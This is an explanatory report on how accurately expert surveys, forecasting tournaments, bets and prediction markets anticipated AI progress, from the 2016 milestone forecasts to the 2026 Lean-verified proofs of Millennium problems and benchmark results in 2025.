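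Asking about occupations instead of tasks changes the forecasts far more. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job, so the full automation of labour should come no later than HLMI. Yet researchers put it 77 years after HLMI in the 2016 survey, 104 years after in 2022 and 69 years after in 2023. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that 774 people answered the occupation question that year, so a handful of odd answers does not explain the gap. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier, while the date for full automation moved 26 years later.

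One difference between the two questions is that the one about all occupations came after a list of particular jobs. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, suspects that most respondents had never thought about human-level AI in such terms and formed an opinion on the spot. Many had spent their careers on problems like computer vision or robot arms, which give little guidance on when machines will replace all workers.

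The headline date also depends on how analysts combine the answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) separates the choice of how to fit a continuous curve to each respondent's three pairs of year and probability from the choice of how to merge the curves. Suppose three researchers put the 50% point at 2035, 2045 and 2120. The median date is 2045. But if their curves give probabilities of 65%, 50% and 10% for that year, the average is only 42%, so the averaged curve reaches 50% later. The 2016 survey has two commonly quoted HLMI dates for a similar reason. The median answer of 40 years gives 2056, and the combined curve gives 2061.

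It is too early to know which of the HLMI dates was most accurate, but the surveys also asked about narrower abilities, and many of those forecasts can be checked against what has happened.

### Scoring the 2016 milestones

In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when 32 milestones, from folding laundry to winning at poker, would be feasible. Feasible meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve the milestone in less than a year if it chose to. Levermore scored the median forecasts in early 2023, six and a half years after the survey. To allow for the year of development, he counted milestones that AI systems had publicly achieved by then as feasible within five and a half years of the survey.

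Levermore judged that AI had met 10 of the 32 milestones, with a 90% range of 7 to 15. The researchers' probabilities implied about nine. To calculate the Brier score, he rounded each probability down to the nearest one that respondents had stated. For example, the median respondent had given AI a 10% chance of writing simple Python programs within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10, so he counted the forecast for five and a half years as 10%.

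The first version of Levermore's (2023) analysis gave a Brier score of 0.19. Two days later he changed two verdicts, which raised the score to 0.21. He decided that AI had not beaten the very best players of the strategy game StarCraft, and that it could explain its moves in a computer game. The number of milestones he counted as met stayed at ten.

The whole change in the score came from the second verdict. StarCraft had a 50% forecast, which earns a penalty of 0.25 whether the event happens or not. Explaining moves had a 10% forecast, whose penalty rose from 0.01 to 0.81 when the verdict became "yes". Averaged over 32 milestones, that one judgement adds:

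$$\frac{0.81-0.01}{32}=0.025$$

Several other verdicts were just as debatable. Alexander counted a good high-school history essay as achieved in 2023, but Levermore, whose cut-off was February, did not. The score would have been 0.24 if he had. A colleague initially disagreed with Levermore about Python, because models had seen sorting programs in their training data. Reversing that verdict as well would bring the score back to 0.19.

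To test for bias, Levermore recalculated the score as if the researchers had expected everything later or sooner than they did:

| Change to every forecast date | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as long | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 1.2 times as long | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| As forecast | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times as soon | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 times as soon | 0.26 | 0.29 |

His summaries differ from these figures by 0.01 in places, but the pattern is the same. With a shift by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the researchers would have scored worse than someone who said 50% every time, so they seem to have judged the overall pace about right.

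They were much worse at predicting which milestones would come first. Nine out of 32 is 28%, and a forecaster who gave every milestone a 28% chance would have scored 0.22, almost the same as the researchers. Levermore was more positive about how well they distinguished between tasks, because the score worsened to 0.31 when he shuffled the forecasts at random among the milestones. That was a single shuffle, and with his rounding the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. The researchers beat that average, but shuffled forecasts are easier to beat than a flat 28% because they put high probabilities on the wrong tasks.

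AI progressed faster than respondents expected in writing and programming, and slower in games and robotics. The clearest case of slower progress was Angry Birds, a mobile game in which players launch birds at structures. The median respondent gave AI a 50% chance of beating the best humans by 2020 and a 90% chance by 2022, but it had not done so by early 2023. Levermore thought the main reason was that no laboratory had seriously tried. If so, the forecast may have been right about what was feasible, and looked worse than it was because only public achievements counted.

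### The same milestones in 2022

The 2022 survey repeated the milestones with the same wording. Most respondents were new, and about 6% had also taken part in 2016. Alexander compared both sets of median forecasts with his own and other judges' verdicts on when AI first met each milestone:

| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | First met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
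| Group unfamiliar objects into classes | 2020–21 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Learn to sort much longer lists than in training | 2021 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2026–27 | 2022 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
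| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best humans at StarCraft | 2020 | 2025 | Not by 2023 |
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Provide telephone banking as well as a human | 2022 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |

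By these verdicts, AI had met the first three milestones before the 2022 survey began. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat professional poker players, including a World Series of Poker champion, yet the median respondent in 2022 expected this to happen in 2027. Grace had kept questions about milestones already met so that the two surveys would match. Some respondents may have thought they had misunderstood these questions, because they assumed nobody would ask about something that had already happened.

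ChatGPT provided a fairer test because it came out about three months after the survey closed. The judges ruled that it met five new milestones, which the researchers had expected to take five, four, five, ten and nine years. Their forecasts for these milestones were much like those they gave for any other hard problem, even though their field was about to produce a system that met them.

Alexander's tally for 2022 was nine milestones met early and none on time or late. No milestone could have been late by 2023, because the earliest median forecast in the 2022 survey was 2024. But AI met eight of the nine before the date by which the researchers had given it a 10% chance of doing so. Even if all 32 forecasts had put the chance for this period at just under 10%, only about three such surprises would be expected. The researchers were overconfident, and their forecasts were too late, although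 a single product, ChatGPT, accounts for much of the error.

Alexander's verdicts are no firmer than Levermore's. His table for 2016 lists AI as having transcribed speech as well as a human in 2022 and reconstructed a 3D scene from video in 2021, but his table for 2022 lists both milestones as unmet.

Researchers did worse in 2022 despite having six more years of evidence. Alexander's explanation is that people tend to pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, and that this number changes little with the date of the survey. They give a task that sounds moderately hard five to ten years, whenever they are asked. In 2016 that happened to be about right for many tasks, but by 2022 the same tasks were months away or already done. He found partial support in the forecast dates, which moved later by a median of three years between the surveys. They would have moved by six years if researchers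 had kept to the same number of years, and not at all if they had kept to the same dates.

The 2022 respondents also did poorly at predicting the order in which AI would achieve the tasks. The correlation between the order they expected and the actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2, depending on the calculation. The task they expected soonest was again Angry Birds.

### Forecasts for famous open problems

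Forecasts for mathematics moved earlier, an exception to the drift toward later dates. Between 2016 and 2022, the median date for proving new theorems worthy of a top journal moved from 2066 to 2037. The median date for matching the best competitors in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, moved from 2051 to 2027.

Solving a famous open problem is much harder than either. The best-known examples are the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million. Todd reports that in the December 2024 survey, the median date for AI to solve an unsolved mathematics problem, "like a Millennium problem", was about 2054, roughly thirty years after the survey.

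Other forecasters expected the breakthrough sooner, though they answered different questions:

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium problem | 50% by about 2054 |
| Expert panel, 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem or substantially helps to | 60% by 2040 |
| Todd | AI makes a breakthrough of this kind | 7% by December 2027 |

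The second row comes from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025). Their exact wording was that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem. This is a lower bar than solving one, because a human mathematician could do much of the work. Murphy and colleagues noted that nearly all the panel's forecasts fell far short of those made by the heads of AI companies.

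Most of the difference between Todd's 7% and the panel's 60% comes from their deadlines, which were December 2027 and 2040. If the chance were the same every year, 60% by 2040 would mean about 6% a year, and about 13% by December 2027. If the panel expected the yearly chance to rise, its forecast for 2027 would be lower and closer to Todd's. Todd and the median expert may therefore have held similar views.

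Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people to foresee what happened in mathematics. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, called it "pure fantasy".

### The proofs of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids. Scientific American reported that an internal OpenAI model proved the equations can "blow up", meaning they sometimes predict an infinite speed, which is impossible in a real fluid. OpenAI checked the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of an argument.

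The announcement came with a dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, were using on a related one. OpenAI denied this. The dispute matters for forecasts that AI will solve a problem by itself, because it concerns how much the model relied on human ideas. The LEAP question avoids this difficulty because it also counts substantial help from AI.

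More results followed within weeks. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 377 of them in October, most of which its model had produced from a single prompt.

On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. It concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed, and *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) calls it the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than OpenAI's on the same day.

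Alpöge's proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. He published no conventional paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A human referee could hardly have checked that, but volunteers verified the code in a day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on 21 November after four checks:

1. **The statement is right.** Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted.
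2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it without errors and obtained the same raw proof file.
3. **It proves that statement.** Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. **The proof is valid.** Several separately written programs checked the raw proof. Two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

This is an unusually clear resolution, and the only open question is how much of the work to credit to AI. Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated attempts, so the Riemann proof clearly satisfies the panel's wording but might not count as AI solving a problem alone. OpenAI's September proof fits the researchers' question better.

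### The size of the miss

The researchers' median date for a Navier–Stokes proof was about 28 years too late. They expected a wait of almost thirty years from December 2024, but the proof took 21 months, which gives a pace multiplier of about 17. METR's 2025 trend for task length had a multiplier of about 1.8. This comparison puts the researchers at a disadvantage, because a trend averages out luck across many measurements, while the date of a single proof can depend heavily on it. Their median also doesn't show how likely they thought a much earlier solution was.

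The 2016 survey shows why the rest of the distribution matters. Its median date for AI proving theorems worthy of top journals was 2066, but respondents also gave a 10% chance of success within ten years. If the proofs of autumn 2026 count, AI reached the milestone almost exactly when those ten years ended. That would make the median about forty years too late, but the result would still fall inside or just outside the forecast's range. Levermore's short label for the milestone is "prove and generate", so a strict judge might also require AI to come up with the theorems.

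Probability scores rank the forecasts differently. An expert who said 60% by 2040 gets a good Brier score of 0.16, even though the event came 14 years before the deadline. Todd's 7% gets a poor score of 0.86. But his forecast covered little more than the period in which the event happened, while the panel's covered fifteen years, so the two may have implied similar chances for 2026. One event also cannot show that a 7% forecast was unreasonable. A better criticism is that Todd predicted progress that was too slow in other mathematics forecasts as well, for related reasons.

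He had not expected models to reach near-maximum scores on FrontierMath so soon. He had also expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers, such as those on FrontierMath or at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and problems that require a new idea.

Direct tests of the models gave little warning either. On 10 August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* reported that a staff member had asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, though it improved a longstanding lower bound on the share of the zeta function's zeros that obey the hypothesis. Anthropic remarked that readers familiar with the problem might have expected the failure. Alpöge released the full proof just over three months later.

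## Forecasting tournaments and bets from 2021 to 2025

Forecasting tournaments reward accuracy and record who was accurate, whereas AI Impacts paid many researchers to take part in its surveys regardless of accuracy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a tournament that a US intelligence agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015 as evidence that such records can identify people who forecast much better than simple baselines. Researchers call the best of these people superforecasters, and most earned the title on questions about world politics. On AI benchmarks, their forecasts were less accurate than those of AI experts, and both groups underestimated progress.

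### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group had released the MATH benchmark, commissioned forecasts of the best score on four benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters worked through Hypermind, a platform that pays people under a proper scoring rule, and gave a full probability distribution for each score. The benchmarks were MATH, MMLU and two vision benchmarks. Something Something v2 tests whether a model recognises what happens in a video, and the adversarial version of CIFAR-10 tests whether it recognises images altered to fool it. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reviews the contest.

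| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Position in the forecast distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | Above the 90% range |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | Above the 90% range |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Inside, towards the top |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 70.4% | 66.6% | Inside, towards the bottom |

The 90% ranges contained two of the four results. Progress was faster than forecast on three benchmarks and slower on the one that measures adversarial robustness.

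The forecasts for MATH were by far the furthest off. The best score was 6.9% when the contest began, and the forecasters expected 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. By 2022, models had almost reached the 52% forecast for 2025. In the first year, the log-odds of the score rose 3.9 times as much as predicted.

The result came from Minerva, which Google released on the day the question resolved. Until then the best score had been about 7%, so if Google had waited one more day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The two ways of measuring a forecast's error in time also disagree. Models passed 12.7% on the forecast date, which is an error of zero, but the score they reached that day had not been expected until about three years later. Nobody could have predicted the release date, but a forecaster could have allowed for a jump by giving some probability to a very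 high score.

A similar jump had already happened on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's publication. Researchers had tried only a few models on MATH by mid-2021, so the low scores were weak evidence that the problems would stay hard. The MATH paper's extrapolation had a similar flaw, since it was based on only four small models.

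The forecasters may not have tried very hard. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 to cover all four years, or about $20 per person per question with 60 to 70 participants. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution could be on some questions. Eli Lifland, a participant who later co-wrote the AI Futures Project's timeline updates, thought there was a 40% chance that his MMLU range would have contained the result without this limit. He thought his MATH range would still have missed.

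Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and an interest in AI, to forecast scores on the MATH benchmark in 2026. Their software let them draw any distribution. Minerva's score in June 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026, so better pay and better software did not prevent the error.

### The second round

Steinhardt, who had thought the 2021 forecasts for MATH were aggressive, published his own forecasts in July 2022. By 30 June 2023, the best score on MATH was 69.6%, from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics. This was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, so his median forecast was slightly too high. The MMLU result, also from GPT-4, was at his 66th percentile. The Metaculus crowd gave similar forecasts and did slightly better.

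The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their distribution. Steinhardt had pointed out in July, a month before their question closed, that their median of 72.5% looked too low, because combining two existing models would already give 74.2%. A participant later suggested that Hypermind's display of the current score had drawn less informed forecasters towards it. This participant had stayed out of the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's score months before the public did.

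Because Steinhardt had written down his reasons, he could also check whether he had been right by luck. He had listed possible improvements to MATH scores and estimated that together they might add 14 percentage points. The actual gain was about 18. Most of the improvements on his list happened, but he had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more text. He had also overlooked that a new record might come from a system with less specialised training than the old one. OpenAI's model was trained on only 1.5 billion tokens of extra mathematical text, far fewer than Minerva.

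The rules affected the result too. Another version of OpenAI's method scored about 10 points higher but used training data the contest did not allow. In August 2023 a version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3%, but the contest barred calculators, because a program can solve some competition problems by trying a thousand answers. This rule alone could have made a forecast of "the best MATH score" wrong by 10 or 15 points.

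*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says the contest showed that AI researchers were better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters still underestimated progress. The evidence that researchers improved is thin, because nobody collected their forecasts in the first year, and Steinhardt's impression that they had expected progress to be too slow came from informal conversations. He suspects that people think more carefully when they have to write down a number.

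The June 2023 MATH score was already above the levels the Hypermind forecasters had first predicted for 2024 and 2025, so the last two rounds added little evidence about how accurate the original forecasts were.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In June 2022, while Steinhardt was preparing his second round, the Forecasting Research Institute began a much larger test of experts against superforecasters, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). It ran until October and had 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and others experts in AI, climate change, nuclear weapons or pandemics. They answered 172 questions, discussed their disagreements and could revise their forecasts. The tournament rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

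By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to four AI outcomes. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long texts, and the last row refers to the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
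| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the three benchmarks, the percentages are probably the chances forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. If so, the results were at the experts' 79th, 75th and 56th percentiles. These errors were modest, since the experts' 80% range, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, would have contained all three results. The superforecasters' range would have missed MATH and MMLU, which were at their 91st and 93rd percentiles. Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, but the benchmark results show overconfidence only for the superforecasters.

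The four outcomes are also weaker evidence than they seem, because better language models contributed to all of them. Multiplying the probabilities gives about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts, which would strongly favour the experts if the outcomes were independent. At the other extreme, if the four outcomes could only happen together, the evidence would be no stronger than the Olympiad result alone, to which the experts gave 3.7 times the superforecasters' probability.

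Part of the superforecasters' error came from not knowing about recent results. In the opening stage, when the median forecast date was July 2022, their 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%. Minerva had already reached 50.3% at the end of June. They raised their forecasts in the final stage, when at least one participant cited Steinhardt's first results as a warning not to underestimate progress. The experts' final median was 80%, almost the same as Steinhardt's forecast for 2024, but his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. Steinhardt attributes the difference to practice in calibration, since new forecasters tend to make their ranges too narrow.

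The participants also expected companies to spend little more on training. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares their forecasts with Epoch AI's estimates:

| Yearly growth in training spending | Range | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 34–91.4% | 2.4 to 7 times |
| XPT superforecasters | 6.4–11% | 1.2 to 1.4 times |
| XPT experts | 5.7–19.5% | 1.2 to 1.7 times |

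About two-thirds of the expert forecasts here came from specialists in AI or in existential risk generally, and the rest came from people in other fields. Participants who gave low forecasts argued that the cost of the largest training runs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, and that the rate of increase could not last. Experts began with much higher forecasts than superforecasters but lowered them after discussion, which seems to have made their forecasts on this question less accurate.

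Todd reports that superforecasters on later panels again expected slower AI progress than any other group. According to Epoch AI, though, the median forecast in one survey about 2025 was mostly accurate.

### Accuracy over all 38 questions

The experts' advantage disappears in the full set of resolved questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters scored nearly the same as experts answering questions in their own field.

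The questions on climate technology probably explain part of this. Both groups expected faster progress than occurred, and the experts were further off:

| Outcome in 2024 | Result | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

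Experts predicted more technological change than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better AI forecasts may therefore be partly due to a general optimism about their own subjects, and not only to knowledge.

Individual participants of either kind failed to beat two mechanical rules, "no change" and "the current trend continues". Both rules do well on questions about rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, and many of the questions were of these types. The result has little bearing on AI benchmarks, where "no change" fails badly. Participants scored far better than a sample of the educated public, whose average score was 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's, which would put a typical member of the public at about the third percentile of the tournament.

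Combining the forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing the right kind of forecaster. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median was more accurate than assuming no change, but it was no more accurate than extrapolating the trend.

A simple model shows why combining forecasts helps less on AI. Suppose each person's error has two parts, a bias $b$ that everyone shares and a personal error with standard deviation $s$. The average of $n$ independent forecasts then has an expected squared error of

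$$b^2+\frac{s^2}{n}$$

Averaging many forecasts removes nearly all the personal error but none of the shared bias. If forecasters share a bias of 20 points too low on a benchmark and their personal errors are typically 15 points, one person typically misses by about 25 points and the average of 100 people by about 20. A median behaves in much the same way. In the XPT, both groups predicted progress that was too slow on the same AI questions, so their errors had a large shared part.

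Accuracy on the short-range questions was almost uncorrelated with how likely participants thought various catastrophes were by 2100. The results so far therefore give little reason to trust one side of the debate about these risks over the other. The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

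### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The Olympiad was also the subject of a public disagreement between Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They had debated the pace of AI progress in November 2021 and looked for a concrete event on which they differed. Under the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), an AI system built before the contest had to win gold within the usual time limits at one of the four Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this a probability of 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

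They staked no money. Christiano offered Yudkowsky "1 bit of epistemic credit" if an AI won gold, meaning that someone who had trusted them equally should then give Yudkowsky twice as much weight. The amount follows from the logarithmic score, using logarithms to base 2:

$$\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08}=1\ \text{bit}\qquad\qquad\log_2\frac{0.92}{0.84}\approx0.13\ \text{bits}$$

The second figure is what Christiano would have earned if no AI had won. He stood to gain much less because both men thought that outcome likely. Readers objected that a full bit was too much for a question neither man had thought much about, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to update less.

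In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold according to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025). The companies had run their models on a computerised approximation of the exam, and Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* calls the medals unofficial. Christiano accepted that the condition had been met, and a prediction market on the question resolved "yes".

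The Brier rule gives these penalties for the four forecasts, with the logarithmic score for comparison:

| Forecaster | Chance of gold | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | 3.77 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 | 2.53 |
| XPT domain experts | 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.45 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 | 1.83 |
| Someone who says 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |

All four did much worse than a coin toss, and their ranking follows the size of the probability they gave. On the Brier score, the superforecasters did only slightly worse than the experts. The gap is clearer on the logarithmic score, where it is 1.3 nats (1.9 bits), almost twice the credit that Yudkowsky won from Christiano.

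Luck played a part in the result. Epoch AI judged that the five solved problems were no harder than problems AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was far harder than any they had solved. A harder set might have kept both models below the threshold. Christiano had put the chance of AI solving the hardest problem at 4%, but he thought gold was more likely because four contests gave AI four chances at an easy set of problems. He had also said that a gold medal would change his mind less if AI didn't solve the hardest problems.

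People closer to the work were not much better informed. Alex Wei, who worked on OpenAI's Olympiad model, recalls in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* thinking gold was "really unlikely in 2025" when a colleague asked in Wei's first week at the company. Traders on the prediction market had lowered the price from 58% to 40% soon after it opened in 2022, and it had reached 69% by July 2024, when Google's systems won silver. Shortly before the 2025 result, the price was still about 50%. It then fell to around 26% because no company had announced an attempt, and most of the remaining uncertainty was about whether any would try.

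Rules about openness can also change the date of such an event. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), which opened that March, requires a system that anyone can inspect, so the two companies' unreleased models did not settle it. After Minerva, the crowd's median moved from about ten years away to seven, or roughly 2029. It later moved to April 2026, with the middle half of the distribution between February 2025 and March 2028. Yudkowsky had complained about a similar requirement in an earlier version of the challenge because it could make a forecast of AI capabilities fail for a reason unrelated to capability.

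### Metaculus's record on AI questions

Olympiad gold is a single event and the XPT had only a few AI questions, but Metaculus has a longer record. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from the site, with prize money, and 69 had resolved clearly by June 2023. The forecasts predicted slower progress on benchmarks than occurred, and faster growth in compute and research papers. They were also slightly too high on economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, but chance could explain that error.

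Only the benchmark questions measured what AI systems could do, and on those the forecasters underestimated progress. The opposite errors, on questions about compute and the number of new papers, do not show that AI capabilities lagged in some areas. One measure of compute was the total computing power of the world's 500 largest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of the field. Most of the questions resolved before or soon after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, so the bias toward underestimating progress predates the surge of attention to AI.

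The forecasts beat chance, but not by much. On the version of the logarithmic score that Metaculus uses for numerical questions, higher is better, and a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the possible range gets zero:

| Questions | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|
| AI questions commissioned in 2019 | 0.70 |
| Earlier Metaculus questions on AI, 2019–2020 | 1.77 |
| All numerical questions on Metaculus | 2.17 |

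About 70% of the commissioned forecasts scored above zero. A smaller group, a mix of the site's best forecasters and AI safety experts, answered the earlier questions. Only 11 of those questions were numerical, so the comparison is rough. Forecasts made about two years ahead were no worse than those made less than a year ahead. Having more forecasters did not improve the forecasts, but every question had at least 25, which may be enough to get most of the benefit of a crowd.

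When the crowd's forecasts were too high, the true value was more often below their 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts had been calibrated, four times as many results would have fallen in the second range as in the first, so the crowd was overconfident as well as biased.

One critic called Metaculus's record on yes/no questions about AI "near chance". Metaculus replied in 2023 with an analysis of all its resolved AI questions, 64 of them yes/no and 88 numerical, and objected to treating a Brier score of 0.207 on the yes/no questions as a coin flip. Lower scores are better, and 0.207 is 17% lower than the 0.25 that always forecasting 50% would earn. That is clearly better than chance, but poor for Metaculus, whose community averaged 0.112 on all subjects a month before questions resolved.

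Much depends on how the site combines its users' forecasts. It publishes a community forecast and its own aggregate, calculated by a method it does not disclose. An earlier tally gave these Brier scores for yes/no questions on AI:

| Time before resolution | Questions | Community forecast | Metaculus's own aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 |
| Six months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 |
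| One year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 |

A year ahead, the community forecast did no better than always guessing 50%, while the aggregate did far better. With 13 questions, one or two surprises could change either figure considerably. But both used the same users' forecasts, so the gap suggests that those users had useful information that the community forecast's simpler method lost.

### When models would match experts

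Some forecasts fail because forecasters do not know what models can already do. In July 2025, Williams, Righetti and colleagues published forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. Most participants expected that it would take until after 2030 for AI to match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions about laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 matched the top team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

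*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8% on the full test. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and o3 outscored 94% of them on the same questions. The test's developers had not expected this either. They write in SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* that models had begun to overtake individual experts a year earlier. Matching the best team is harder than outscoring individual experts, but participants who knew about those results would have had good reason to expect it well before 2030.

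The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* recounts a 2025 disagreement about when AI would match the best human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver expected it to take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that models had probably matched superforecasters on its benchmark of forecasts about real events. It expected many of the newest systems to rank above them on questions drawn from datasets. On that benchmark, Cowen's range was right and Silver's earliest date was about nine years too late.

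## Short-range surveys and expert panels since 2025

Most tournament questions concerned outcomes several years away. Since late 2024, two organisations have collected many shorter-range forecasts. AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, runs a yearly survey open to anyone, and the Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts about once a month. Respondents to the first AI Digest survey predicted most of the December 2025 benchmark scores closely. The panel expected slower progress, and models exceeded several of its forecasts within months.

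### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents, mainly through social media and a newsletter. Epoch AI describes them as fairly junior. Although 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, four-fifths of those had five years or less. The respondents expected faster progress than most people in the field. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

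Five questions were about the best benchmark score at the end of 2025. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 means matching an expert's reference solution, so scores can exceed 1. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Pace multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.7 |
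| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.9 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

The multipliers compare rises in log-odds, except for RE-Bench, whose scores are not percentages. Progress was faster than forecast on two benchmarks, slower on one and about as forecast on the other two.

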